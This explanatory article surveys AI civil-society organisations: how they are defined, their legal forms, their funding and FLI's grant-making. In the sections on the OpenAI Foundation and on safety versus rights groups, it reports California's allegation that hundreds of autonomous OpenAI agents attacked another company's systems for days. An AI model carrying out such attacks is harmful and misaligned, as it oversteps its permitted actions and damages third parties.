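# Civil-society organisations in AI safety and technology ethics: what they do and how their influence is assessed

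## What counts as a civil-society organisation in AI

A civil-society organisation is a non-profit body that pursues a public purpose and is formally independent of the state and of companies. In artificial intelligence (AI), such organisations fund safety research, publish studies, lobby legislators, support lawsuits, teach the public and build coalitions. Their concerns range from hiring software that screens out disabled applicants to the possibility that humans will lose control of a future AI system. They cannot pass laws, and few of them build AI systems, so they depend on persuading legislators, judges, engineers and voters.

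Several everyday terms mean nearly the same thing as "civil-society organisation". A "non-profit" does not distribute profits to owners, a "non-governmental organisation" (NGO) is separate from the state, and a "charity" has a legal status that brings tax advantages. A trade association can be both non-profit and non-governmental, but most people would hesitate to call it civil society.

### Purpose, profit and independence

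Scholars usually start with five features. *In Search of the Nonprofit Sector II* (Salamon and Anheier, 1992) describes non-profit bodies as formally constituted, non-governmental, self-governing, non-profit-distributing and to some extent voluntary. The list does not include public purpose, so a chess club could satisfy all five. In the US, that requirement comes from tax law. A University of Oregon textbook explains that US non-profits receive their tax exemption in exchange for working towards the public good, a term that is applied broadly.

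The public-purpose test is loose, but it can rule out some non-profits. The European AI Forum is a non-profit under Belgian law, an umbrella for national AI associations from 13 countries, with no tie to any party or public institution. b2match's *European AI Forum* gives its aim as advancing the European AI agenda "from the perspective of entrepreneurship and innovation". That reads like the aim of a business association, and the UN Guiding Principles Reporting Framework's *Civil Society Organizations (CSOs)* entry expressly excludes business associations.

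*Nonprofit organizations definition*, a textbook chapter, explains that a non-profit may end the year with a surplus but may not distribute it to owners or directors. Morris (2000), in *Defining the non-profit sector*, objected that the five-feature definition excludes mutual-aid organisations, which provided much of the nineteenth-century English health care and housing she studied. Definitions also disagree about trade unions. The textbook chapter counts them as non-profits, while the EU's financial rules of 2024, as worded in the European Union Agency for Railways' *Non-governmental organisation* entry, exclude unions and political parties from the category of NGO. Whether a union that bargains over automated scheduling counts as a civil-society organisation therefore depends on the definition used.

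Independence is the hardest criterion to apply in AI, because the companies have so much money and so much of the expertise. It is better judged by who controls an organisation than by where its income comes from. The test is who appoints the directors and whether they could act against a funder's interest, so an organisation can take a company's money and still pass. The UN's industrial classification once used an income test, which excluded bodies that drew half or more of their income from fees or government. Salamon and Anheier objected that this would exclude most American non-profit hospitals and universities. How far donors steer the organisations they fund is a separate question, and harder to observe.

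### Three hard cases

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and IBM founded the Partnership on AI (PAI) in 2016 as a forum on responsible AI. Apple joined early on, and many non-profits became members. PAI is a US charity with a public purpose and no shareholders. According to Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*, its bylaws require equal numbers of company and non-profit directors. The directors approve the overall research strategy but do not decide the findings of individual projects, and the main corporate gifts are general support that donors cannot earmark. In 2025, companies supplied 53% of revenue and philanthropy 47%, according to Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026). A rule excluding organisations that get more than half their income from corporate gifts would put PAI outside civil society by three percentage points, which seems a poor way to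 settle the question.

Control of the Partnership on AI (PAI) is mixed by design, since neither bloc of directors outnumbers the other and the board as a whole must approve each new partner. The rights group Access Now resigned in 2020 after about a year in the partnership. In its resignation letter, the group said that civil society's role was shrinking and that it had seen no sign that PAI had changed the attitude of member companies. Terah Lyons, PAI's executive director at the time, replied that PAI works closely with technology companies to adjust their behaviour, as VentureBeat reported in *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI*. According to the same article, PAI rarely discloses which members contributed to a given policy paper, so an outsider can hardly tell whether a company influenced it.

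One member's disappointment does not show that the companies ran PAI. Access Now also complained of "radically differing views" among the members, and a forum that needs both companies and non-profits will tend to produce texts too mild for a group that wants bans, even if no company controls it. Non-profits have continued to join, with four added to PAI's list in April 2026. When Partnership on AI (2026) announced a $500,000 grant the following month, it counted itself among the "civil society organizations" in the funding round. PAI only partly fits that label. It meets the criteria of purpose and non-profit status, but it does not fully meet the criterion of independence because it is a joint venture between civil society and the industry.

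The independence test is hard to apply to the AI4People Institute for the same reason. By its own account, Michelangelo Baracchi Bonvicini, Robert Madelin and the philosopher Luciano Floridi launched it at the European Parliament in February 2018 to press European institutions to act on AI. It is registered in Belgium as a non-profit. But according to Atomium-EISMD, the European institute of which Bonvicini is president, its founding members included Google, Meta, Microsoft, Audi, Fujitsu and Johnson & Johnson, and its members include both company representatives and academic experts on AI ethics. These firms had a direct stake in the European rules that AI4People set out to shape. A scientific committee led by Floridi wrote its best-known report, which suggests some intellectual independence. But its non-profit status doesn't show how the academics and companies divide decisions between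 them, which one would need to know to classify the institute with confidence.

The OpenAI Foundation reverses the relation between charity and company, because the charity owns part of the company and governs it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a non-profit and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In an October 2025 reorganisation, the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated mission as well as returns for its shareholders, and the non-profit took the name OpenAI Foundation. The California Attorney General's Office (2025) announced in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* that it had won concessions to keep charitable assets in use for their intended purpose.

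Under OpenAI's present structure, the Foundation appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time (OpenAI, *Our structure*). It held 26% of the shares when the restructuring deal closed, with a right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The Foundation can also veto new model releases, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. In May 2026 a jury rejected Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's departure from its original form (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

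The Foundation formally has a great deal of power over the company, but largely the same people run both. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard from critics of the deal. The two exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher. Christiano joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the agreement with California required a second director who isn't on the company's board. Judith Bell, a foundation executive quoted in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*, said the overlap "does not speak to independent decision-making". More than 60 organisations concerned about what happens to the charitable assets have joined a coalition called Eyes on OpenAI.

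At the end of 2025, the OpenAI Foundation's shares and share rights were worth about $167 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That makes it the largest charity in the United States, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave away about $41 million in 2025, roughly 0.025% of its holdings, though the reorganisation had closed only two months before the year ended.

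The OpenAI Foundation passes the public-purpose test, since it lists medical research and "AI resilience" among its programmes. It also has no owners to receive profits. The scorecard alleges a pattern of self-dealing, in which OpenAI does business with firms where its executives and directors hold personal stakes, but such deals bear only indirectly on the Foundation's own duty not to distribute profit. The Foundation fails the independence test, at least as matters stood in late 2026, because it would need votes from people who also direct the company to act against the company's commercial interest. In November 2026 the California Attorney General's Office sued the Foundation and the company over a cyberattack by OpenAI's agents. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* treats the two as a unit for its own purposes, referring to the defendants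 together as "OpenAI".

### Legal forms and registers

American groups sort themselves by sections of the tax code. A 501(c)(3) is a charity whose donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, but it may lobby only within limits and may not support or oppose candidates. A 501(c)(4) is a social-welfare organisation. It may lobby without limit for its purposes and take some part in elections, as long as elections are not its main activity, but its donors generally get no deduction. A political action committee (PAC) raises money to spend on elections and must disclose its donors to the election authorities.

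Each legal form lacks something another offers, so a single group often runs two or three linked bodies. The charity collects tax-deductible gifts and pays for research and education. The social-welfare arm does the heavier lobbying, and a PAC, if there is one, backs candidates. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) is a 501(c)(4) with a linked 501(c)(3) foundation. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy charity in San Francisco, has an Action Fund for lobbying. These bodies may share a name and some staff but must keep separate accounts, so anyone checking what "the organisation" spends on lobbying has to ask which legal entity is meant.

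Europe has no exact counterpart to this set of legal forms. Belgium offers the international non-profit association (AISBL), which is popular with groups that want a base near the EU institutions. Germany has the registered association and the charitable limited company (gGmbH). British campaigners sometimes pair a registered charity with an ordinary non-profit company, for much the same reason that Americans pair a 501(c)(3) with a 501(c)(4).

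Lobby registers cover all of these forms. The EU Transparency Register's *Guidelines* apply to anyone who tries to influence EU policy or legislation, whatever their legal form, and cover meetings, open letters and commissioned research, among other activities. This is considerably broader than the American sense of lobbying, which concerns specific legislation. Registration is voluntary in principle, but in practice a group needs it to meet a member of the European Commission or speak at a public hearing of a parliamentary committee. It brings no official recognition or approval, so the registration number on AI4People's website is no evidence about whether it belongs to civil society.

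The registers also contain limited financial information. The Future Society, an AI governance group with American 501(c)(3) status, has been in the EU register since 2018. For 2023 it declared the equivalent of two full-time lobbyists and no lobbying costs, according to LobbyFacts' *The Future Society*. It did not have to declare any, because organisations that describe themselves as non-commercial have been exempt from giving a lobbying budget since September 2021. Germany keeps its own register for contacts with the Bundestag and the federal government, and the categories there do give some information about legal status. The German Bundestag's Lobbyregister entry *appliedAI Institute for Europe gGmbH* (2026) lists that Munich institute among private bodies with recognised charitable status.

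### Safety groups and rights groups

Organisations that pass the tests still disagree about which harms to worry about. Safety groups are concerned mainly with severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI. They most fear losing control of systems more capable than people, or someone using such systems to make a biological weapon. These groups grew out of two overlapping circles, the study of existential risk and effective altruism. Existential risk means threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects, and the best-known academic home for the philosophers and technologists who studied it was the Future of Humanity Institute, which operated at Oxford from 2005 to 2024. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good, and many of its members came to rank AI near the top of their priorities.

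Rights groups focus mainly on harm to civil rights, privacy, work or consumers from AI already in use. They worry, for example, that a faulty face match will lead to a wrongful arrest, or that a benefits system will cut people off without giving a reason. They grew out of the digital-rights organisations of the early internet, such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, founded in 1990, and the older tradition of civil-rights law, which has long dealt with discrimination in housing, lending, hiring and policing. In its resignation letter, Access Now made demands typical of such groups. It called for human rights impact assessments, "red lines" around certain uses, and a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, and contrasted these measures with softer approaches based on ethics or on weighing risks.

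The common division between rights groups, which deal with present harms, and safety groups, which deal with speculative ones, was always too simple, and events have made it even less accurate. California's complaint against OpenAI alleges that hundreds of autonomous agents attacked another company's systems for about two and a half days in July 2026. Safety groups had warned of something close to this for years, and the state sued under laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance, which consumer advocates know well.

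Four organisations illustrate the range:

- The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which the physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn and others set up in 2014, is a safety group that makes grants and campaigns on extreme risks from technology, above all AI.
- The Center for Humane Technology (CHT), whose co-founder Tristan Harris once worked on design ethics at Google, began with the damage social media does to attention and mental health and now applies a similar critique to AI.
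- The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a Washington rights group that dates from 1994, works on privacy, free expression and civil rights in technology policy.
- AI for People is a small association with European roots that promotes the use of AI for social good.

CHT fits both labels, since it worries about chatbots that harm teenagers and about a reckless race between laboratories. So does Encode, a youth-led group that started in 2020 by opposing algorithms in California's bail system and in 2024 co-sponsored a state bill on catastrophic risk. Groups from both camps have also joined the Partnership on AI. An older member list included FLI and the Future of Humanity Institute alongside CDT, the ACLU and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, and FLI, CDT and the ACLU were still partners in 2025.

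Two other organisations have names similar to AI for People. AI for the People Inc., created by the policy analyst Mutale Nkonde, is a New York non-profit that campaigns for racial justice in technology. AI4People is a Belgian-registered institute whose early supporters included Google, Meta and Microsoft. A careless researcher can credit one organisation with another's work. For example, the 2018 ethical framework, which has about 2,500 citations by its publisher's count, came from AI4People.

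## How four organisations divide their work

FLI spent $46.19 million in 2025 and gave more than half of it away. CDT spent $8.77 million in 2024, most of it on its own staff. CHT works largely through the media, and AI for People relies on volunteers.

All but the smallest US charities must file a detailed annual return, usually Form 990, which the public can read. The form sorts spending by type, such as salaries or travel, and more roughly by programme. It has no heading for coalition work and does not separate research from advocacy, so any estimate of how much effort a group gives to each activity involves some guesswork.

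### Two budgets

Besides Tegmark and Tallinn, FLI's founders were Anthony Aguirre, Viktoriya Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark, according to EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute*. FLI reported no salaries from 2014 to 2020 and spent no more than $3 million in any of those years, according to tax data in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it coins worth about $666 million. FLI had four employees that year, according to Intellispect, a site that republishes tax returns. By 2024 it had 29 and an office in Europe, according to Siviq, a similar site.

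The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page lists $46.19 million in spending for 2025: $26.72 million (58%) on grants, $6.46 million (14%) on contract and professional fees, $5.79 million (13%) on media and outreach, and $5.02 million (11%) on personnel. The rest went on events, travel and office costs.

CDT has its headquarters in Washington and an office in Brussels. Executive pay made up 9% of its 2024 spending and other salaries 52%, according to ProPublica's *Center For Democracy And Technology*. Its 2024 tax return lists senior staff for surveillance, free expression, competition and AI governance, so CDT seems to be organised by field of law and policy. Two of the eight paid people on that list worked on AI governance. No job title on the 2023 list mentioned AI.

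FLI mainly distributes money, while CDT mainly employs experts. The contrast holds in a stricter comparison that uses the same form for the same year. In 2024, salaries and executive pay made up 16% of FLI's spending and 61% of CDT's.

FLI's staff looks small as a percentage of its spending, but its personnel bill of $5.02 million in 2025 was close to the $5.38 million that CDT, an established Washington policy group, paid in salaries in 2024. FLI has a much larger grants budget on top of that.

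CDT's spending pattern is also much steadier than FLI's. Pay made up between 47% and 61% of CDT's spending in every year from 2011 to 2024, while the total more than doubled. At FLI, grants to organisations made up 98% of spending in 2022, 42% in 2024 and 58% in 2025. Its media and communications costs rose from $0.96 million in 2023, according to Future of Life Institute's *Audited Financial Statements*, to about six times that in 2025. FLI's mix of spending could look quite different the year after.

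### What the headings hide

Most budget lines show the form of a payment but little about its purpose. If FLI gives money to someone who makes educational videos about AI, the payment counts as a grant. If FLI hired an agency to make the same videos, the cost would probably fall under professional fees or media, and if its own staff made them, most of the cost would fall under personnel. One of FLI's 2024 grants also paid for education. It gave the Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit, $247,000 for a course and toolbox on imagining future worlds.

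The heading "contract and professional fees" also combines technical research, publicity and lobbying. According to Siviq, FLI's largest contractors in 2024 included Mithril Security ($1.45 million for research and development on computing security), Bryson Gillette ($1.12 million for communications) and the law firm Dentons ($0.44 million for strategic and lobbying advice).

FLI has also changed how it classifies its spending. Future of Life Institute's *Statements of Financial Position* put its 2023 grants at $9.86 million, while the later audited accounts put them at $9.20 million. The difference of about $658,000 matches almost to the dollar a line for "contracts and awards" that the later accounts include among other programmes. The share of spending reported as grants fell by four percentage points, although the work itself did not change.

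A breakdown of spending by programme comes closer to measuring effort. In its 2024 return, FLI assigned $8.86 million (56% of programme spending) to grants and prizes, $3.94 million (25%) to education and outreach, and $3.05 million (19%) to policy. The policy programme combines research, outreach and advocacy. FLI reported only $401,201 of lobbying that year, so most of what it calls policy work is not lobbying in the legal sense.

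CDT's salary figure covers nearly everything the group does, so it doesn't show how much effort goes into each activity. A CDT lawyer might write a technical analysis, brief a Senate office and join a coalition call on the same day. The same salary pays for all three, and only a timesheet could separate them. Coalition work requires little spending beyond salaries, so a group could put a great deal of effort into it without that effort appearing separately in its accounts.

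### FLI's related organisations

Another complication is that some of FLI's grants go to its own sister organisations. The largest figures in its history come mostly from these transfers.

FLI's grants fell from $372.7 million in 2022 to under $10 million in 2023 because by then it had lost or passed on most of Buterin's gift. FLI recorded $665.9 million of non-cash gifts in 2021, but it lost $124 million on asset sales that year and ended December with net assets of $537 million. In 2022 it lost another $151 million on investments and moved most of what was left to other non-profit bodies. Its accounts classify those transfers as grants. FLI itself held only $11.6 million at the end of 2022, so it could not have made grants on a similar scale in 2023.

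Schedule I, the part of Form 990 that lists grants to US organisations, names two of the recipients. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, a commercial copy of those entries, lists $162.6 million to establish the Lightcone Foundation and $25.0 million to establish and fund the Future of Life Foundation, and describes both as related organisations. Together, the two grants make up half of the $372.7 million. Kindora dates them to 2025, but that must be a labelling error, since the recipients' own returns record the same sums in 2022.

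That leaves about $185 million. *The little-known AI group that got $660 million* (Bordelon, 2024) quotes an FLI spokesperson as saying that the "vast majority" of the unspent gift had gone to a donor-advised fund and to non-profits that mainly manage assets. A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity from which the donor recommends later grants. Most of the $185 million probably went into such a fund, although the two Schedule I entries are not enough to confirm this.

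The Lightcone Foundation is closely tied to FLI. Its 2022 return, as copied by Siviq, shows no employees and a board of four, all of them also directors of FLI. It ended that year with $147.7 million. According to FLI's *Financial Statements* for 2025, Lightcone supplied $45.2 million of FLI's $45.4 million revenue that year. So some of the money FLI granted in 2022 has probably come back to it, and FLI has granted part of that money again. Anyone who adds up FLI's grants across these years risks counting the same dollars twice.

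How much of FLI's ordinary giving stays within the family varies by year:

- In 2023, the share was probably about 70%. Kindora lists a second grant to Lightcone, of $6.5 million. Lightcone's 2022 return has no room for it and FLI's 2024 list does not include it, which leaves 2023 as the likely year. Grants to other organisations would then have come to about $2.7 million.
- In 2024, the share was under 3% of grants to US organisations. The only clear case is $169,000 for Wise Ancestors, a biodiversity group. Aguirre, FLI's executive director, sat on its board by the following year.
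- In 2025, the share was probably small too. The audited accounts do not name the recipients of the $26.72 million, but their note on related parties mentions no grants from FLI to its sister bodies. Only Schedule I for that year can settle the matter.

The Future of Life Foundation has the most distinct task of the sister bodies. Its stated purpose includes "developing and supporting institutions" that reduce extreme risks from technology. It had no staff and spent nothing in 2022, its first year, according to its return on Siviq. Bordelon reports that by 2024 FLI planned to use it to start three to five new organisations a year. If those organisations survive, they will have their own names, boards and accounts, and little of their work will appear in FLI's budget.

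The two bodies also share costs. At the end of 2025 the Foundation owed FLI $959,308 for payroll and other expenses, while FLI owed the Foundation $430,343 for consulting. Tegmark, FLI's president, took no pay from FLI in 2024 but received $457,840 from a related organisation. FLI's reported personnel costs are therefore a poor measure of how many people the wider group employs, or even of what FLI costs to run.

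Aguirre also sits on the boards of Future of Life Europe, Future of Life Asia, Future of Life Action and Research, and the Windfall Trust. Because of this overlap, "FLI" can refer to a single charity or to a loose group of them, and news reports seldom specify which. A shared director does not show that one body controls another.

### CHT and AI for People

Tristan Harris, Aza Raskin and Randima Fernando launched CHT in 2018, building on Harris's earlier campaign, Time Well Spent. It is based in San Francisco and, like FLI and CDT, has 501(c)(3) status. Its programmes have included a podcast, *Your Undivided Attention*, and an online course for people who design technology. It also promotes new laws and has backed lawsuits against technology companies.

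Education and persuasion are CHT's most visible work, but visibility is a poor guide to how a group divides its effort. Bordelon describes FLI as best known for a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in advanced AI research, yet a letter costs very little compared with a grants programme. A successful podcast may need two or three people, while a less visible policy team may need ten. Without a breakdown of CHT's spending by programme, it is unclear whether education and persuasion take most of its money or staff time.

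Far less is recorded about AI for People. The association held a workshop in 2020, but it is unclear whether it still operates in 2026. Volunteer bodies often become inactive without formally dissolving, and a working website would not prove that the association is still active.

Money would also be the wrong measure for such a group, because twenty volunteers each giving one evening a week would supply about two full-time jobs' worth of work at almost no recorded cost. A membership list, a programme of recent events or a set of minutes would be better evidence than accounts. Without such evidence, AI for People mainly shows how little trace a small organisation can leave.

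### Planned or accidental

Of the four organisations, one funds research, one analyses law, one reaches the public and one brings volunteers together. These roles complement each other, but there is little sign that anyone planned them. FLI, the richest of the four, included neither CHT nor CDT in its 2024 list of US grants, so it was not paying those two to fill particular roles. The organisations' work also overlaps a good deal. FLI, CHT and CDT all work on policy, and FLI spends millions on the kind of outreach CHT is known for.

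The founders explain more of how the four organisations divide their work. FLI's first major project was a grant programme for AI safety research, with seed money from Elon Musk, and giving grants has remained its largest activity. Its five founders were still its five directors in 2024. CDT's founder, Jerry Berman, came from the Electronic Frontier Foundation and had long worked on civil liberties law, and CDT still hires mainly people who can argue about legislation. Harris's years at Google help explain why CHT began with the way apps hold people's attention.

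At least at FLI, donors have affected the scale of the work more than its direction. Without Buterin's gift, FLI could not have spent $46 million in a year. CDT could not match that spending, since its net assets of $16 million at the end of 2024 would have covered less than two years of its own costs. But FLI was already making grants before the gift, and it describes the gift as unconditional. Buterin has since said that his donation does not mean he agrees with FLI's current political stance (CryptoPotato, *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI's Push on AI Safety*), which suggests that he did not set FLI's direction.

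FLI and CDT are both 501(c)(3) charities, so legal status cannot explain the difference between them. The limit on lobbying did not hold FLI back in 2024 either, when it spent about two-fifths of the $1 million the law allowed. Tax law probably does help explain how FLI arranges its sister bodies. A US charity that relies on one very large gift may count as a private foundation, and private foundations pay a penalty tax on most lobbying. FLI avoids that classification by being a "supporting organisation", a charity that exists to help another public charity. It formally supports the Future of Life Foundation, which is newer than FLI.

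FLI's group has planned its division of work, with one body to hold assets, another to start organisations, and FLI itself to make grants and campaign. The division across the four organisations looks more like the result of separate histories. Each group kept doing what its founders knew how to do, and funding expanded some of these activities much more than others.

| | FLI | CHT | CDT | AI for People |
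|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | 2014 | 2018 | 1994 | Not established |
| Location | United States, with a European office | San Francisco | Washington, with a Brussels office | European roots |
| Main purpose | Reducing extreme risks from technology | Reducing harm from the design of technology | Protecting rights in technology policy | Promoting AI for social good |
| Staff | 29 employees (2024) | Number not established | Paid specialists, $5.4 million in pay (2024) | Volunteers |
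| Annual spending | $46.2 million (2025) | Not established | $8.8 million (2024) | Not established |
| Main activity | Grants, 58% of spending | Public education and persuasion, judging by visible work | Policy research and advocacy by staff, with pay at 61% of spending | Events, judging by a thin record |
| Other activities | Outreach, policy work, starting new organisations | Policy work, support for lawsuits | Coalitions | Not established |
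| Main gap in the evidence | Grants include transfers to sister bodies | No split of spending by programme | Salaries do not separate research from advocacy | Unclear whether it is still active |

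## Grant-making

A grant is money that a funder gives an outside person or organisation for an agreed purpose, without buying a product or service. The recipient, or grantee, designs the work and usually keeps the results. Grants are FLI's largest expense. CDT, like many groups, receives grants from other funders.

Commissioned work differs from grants because the funder orders it, specifies its contents and takes delivery. FLI's payments to contractors such as Mithril Security are for commissioned work, but some of its grants are close to commissions. According to Future of Life Institute's *Grantmaking work*, FLI also pays for "collaborations" that directly support its own projects, such as film production on autonomous weapons, and its staff work closely with the recipients. Other grants give the recipient much more freedom. Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants* lists Unmasking AI,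 a project on technology companies and governments, and FLI has no editorial control over its reporting.

A fellowship supports a person, often a student, through a period of research or training. A prize rewards finished work, so entrants risk going unpaid. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, awarded $225,000 to six entries in its 2023 AI Worldviews Contest, hoping to find arguments that might change its views on AI risk.

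Regranting means passing donors' money on to other organisations that do the work. It lets donors rely on someone else's knowledge of a field, but choosing the recipients also costs money. For example, Open Philanthropy gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) $100,000 mainly to organise and administer a call for research proposals.

### From the call to the final report

The Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s second research round is an example of competitive grant-making. The call for proposals, *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017), gave applicants about two months to send a summary of 200 to 500 words, a draft budget and a CV. A panel chosen by FLI screened these and invited the best applicants to write a full proposal of five to 15 pages. Outside experts then reviewed the proposals confidentially, and a panel of scientists ranked them and adjusted the budgets. The main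 criterion was expected positive impact per dollar.

FLI recommended the grants to a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which sent the money to the winning researchers' universities or other non-profits. Those institutions could keep at most 15% for overhead, meaning administration and other general costs.

Recipients of multi-year grants had to report each year on their research and spending. A committee could then renew, cut, increase or end the grant. Annual renewal gives a funder some protection against projects that make no progress, but it is harder on researchers. FLI's first round also paid out year by year, and feedback from grantees persuaded Open Philanthropy that true multi-year grants would have made planning and hiring easier.

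Grants can be small. In 2015 FLI gave $49,310 to AI Impacts, a project that studies the likely course of AI development. Grace (2015) reports in *New funding for AI Impacts* that this money and a smaller grant from another funder were enough for one part-time researcher for a little over a year, plus some extra for workshops and the website.

### FLI as a funder

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) became a funder through a January 2015 open letter that called for research on keeping AI "robust and beneficial". Many leading AI researchers signed it, and Elon Musk pledged $10 million, saying their agreement had persuaded him. Nearly 300 applicants competed in the first round, and FLI chose 37 projects to receive about $7 million, according to its *$11M AI safety research program launched*.

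The 37 projects ranged from technical research to law. Owain Evans proposed algorithms that could learn what people want even though people procrastinate and make mistakes. Thomas Dietterich worked on AI systems that recognise unfamiliar situations and ask humans for help. Peter Asaro studied who should be liable when an autonomous system causes harm. The only grant for a research centre, $1.5 million, went to the philosopher Nick Bostrom at Oxford.

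The terms of Musk's donation let FLI spend only $6 million of it on this round, at $2 million a year for three years. This made it almost impossible to use the whole budget if any winning project lasted only one or two years. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, partly to solve that problem and partly because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. Its *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) reports that FLI told finalists that requests below $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Open Philanthropy suspected that this pressure on budgets had led some strong applicants to withdraw, and that it helped explain why deep learning, the technique behind nearly all of today's leading AI systems, was under-represented among the winners.

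The 2018 round was smaller and narrower. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) *2018 Annual Report* (2019) records $2 million for 10 projects, again from Musk. Every project had to concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which FLI defined as AI able to outperform humans on all cognitive tasks. FLI chose this focus because, it said, new funders had entered AI safety since 2015 but mostly paid for work on nearer-term problems.

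In June 2021, after Vitalik Buterin's gift, FLI announced a $25 million programme on existential risk. It launched fellowships for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers that September, according to CHAI's *Future of Life Fellowships Announcement* (2021). The doctoral fellowship, named after Buterin, lasts five years. At universities in the US, UK and Canada, it covers tuition, fees and a stipend of up to $40,000 a year, plus $10,000 a year for research costs, according to Oregon State University's *AI Existential Safety PhD Fellowship 2026*.

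FLI later funded work beyond technical research, including studies of nuclear war, and in 2024 it added a fellowship on US-China AI governance. Future of Life Institute's *Realising Aspirational Futures* (2024) invited designs for institutions that could govern AGI worldwide. Another call that year offered up to $4 million for work against the concentration of power through AI. FLI also gave $1.5 million to the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group founded by atomic scientists in 1945, for an 18-month project on AI and global risks such as nuclear war. According to Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus* (2024), the grant would fund workshops, policy fellows and research, and the project would end with a summit in Washington in 2026.

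The turn to the public is clearest in the Future of Life Institute's *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI*, a programme of up to $5 million that closed to applicants in February 2025. FLI argued that lawmakers understand the risks of AI but feel too little pressure to act, because they underestimate how worried their constituents are. It wanted professional organisers who could apply lessons from other grassroots campaigns. The 14 projects it chose included work with German and Greek trade unions, a campaign to build "parent power", a survey of how Buddhist communities might engage with AI safety, and training for students to organise others. One grantee campaigns for an international moratorium on scaling up AI.

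A second call, the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) *Request for Proposals on religious projects*, offered up to $1.5 million. Applicants had to identify "red lines" that AI must not cross, and they could not use the money for lobbying. The 16 winners include Islamic scholars from the Middle East and North Africa, a Reform Jewish project to inform rabbis, and a network of about 350 churches. The eight institutional grants that FLI has highlighted for 2025 also include a faith-based initiative in Utah, along with film and television projects by HITRECORD, a "pro-family" AI project, and fellowships for people starting careers in European AI policy.

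The shift may be smaller in money terms than these lists suggest. Even if FLI had paid out the whole $5 million in 2025, the money would have made up less than a fifth of that year's $26.72 million in grants. FLI also continued to take applications for technical fellowships until January 2026, but it accepted none in autumn 2026. FLI's *Fellowships* page describes this as a pause to reassess the programme and gives no date for a decision. If the fellowships do not return, FLI will have ended its longest-running support for technical researchers.

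### Funders with other priorities

Coefficient Giving spends far more on AI than FLI does. Since January 2024 it had given more than $205 million to groups "navigating transformative AI", according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published soon after the funder changed its name from Open Philanthropy. That is roughly $100 million a year, nearly four times FLI's grants in 2025. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, as Transformer discloses. Open Philanthropy's list of AI grants from around early 2025 includes $5.4 million for an AI governance programme at Oxford, $4.1 million for the research group Epoch AI and $3.0 million for the Centre for the Governance of AI.

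Much of this giving is field-building, which is spending meant to increase the number of people and institutions working on a subject. Coefficient Giving has a team for it. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Asya writes that the team's remit is roughly to increase the amount of talent working on catastrophic risks.

Ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Mellon, created the pooled fund Humanity AI and plan to give away $500 million through it over five years. In May 2026 the fund announced more than $18 million in new grants (Mellon Foundation, *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, 2026), though only about $8 million of that had recipients at the time. The Center for Democracy and Technology received $500,000, equivalent to about 6% of its 2024 spending. The AI Now Institute, which studies the effects of AI on labour, climate and government,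 received the same amount. A further $3 million went to AI Civics, a programme that will bring communities together in libraries to discuss how they want AI used.

The remaining $10 million was for an open call that Humanity AI (2026) launched in September for community-led projects. The call covers education, work and the arts, but catastrophic risk is not one of its themes. It is open to applicants who want to challenge AI as well as those who want to build it.

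In Europe, 17 funders give jointly through the European AI & Society Fund. It supported 60 organisations and 14 fellows in 27 countries in 2025, according to its *Annual report 2025*. More than half of the grantees are social and environmental justice organisations, and their work includes court cases and toolkits for policymakers. The fund also offers rapid grants, which are better suited than a six-month competition to groups that need to react to a sudden change in EU policy.

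### Do funders set the agenda?

Critics of AI safety philanthropy argue that a few donors decide what the whole field works on. The argument holds only if a few funders supply most of the money, researchers choose work that attracts funding, and the funders share one outlook. If the funders disagreed, researchers could choose among them, and no single agenda would result.

The first premise is plausible for non-profit safety research. Transformer reports that federal agencies have little interest in funding alignment, the study of how to make AI act according to human values. Most organisations in and around AI safety therefore turn to donors who are already worried about advanced AI. A few of these donors also pay for many of the training programmes. But without a total for the field, nobody can calculate what share Coefficient Giving's $205 million represents. There are also smaller safety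 funders. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, for example, offered about $10 million in autumn 2026. AI companies also fund a good deal of safety research themselves, over which philanthropists have no direct say.

The premise looks much weaker when rights groups are included. If Humanity AI spends its $500 million evenly across the years, it will give about as much each year as Coefficient Giving has been giving for AI. The OpenAI Foundation has larger holdings than either but has so far given away very little of them.

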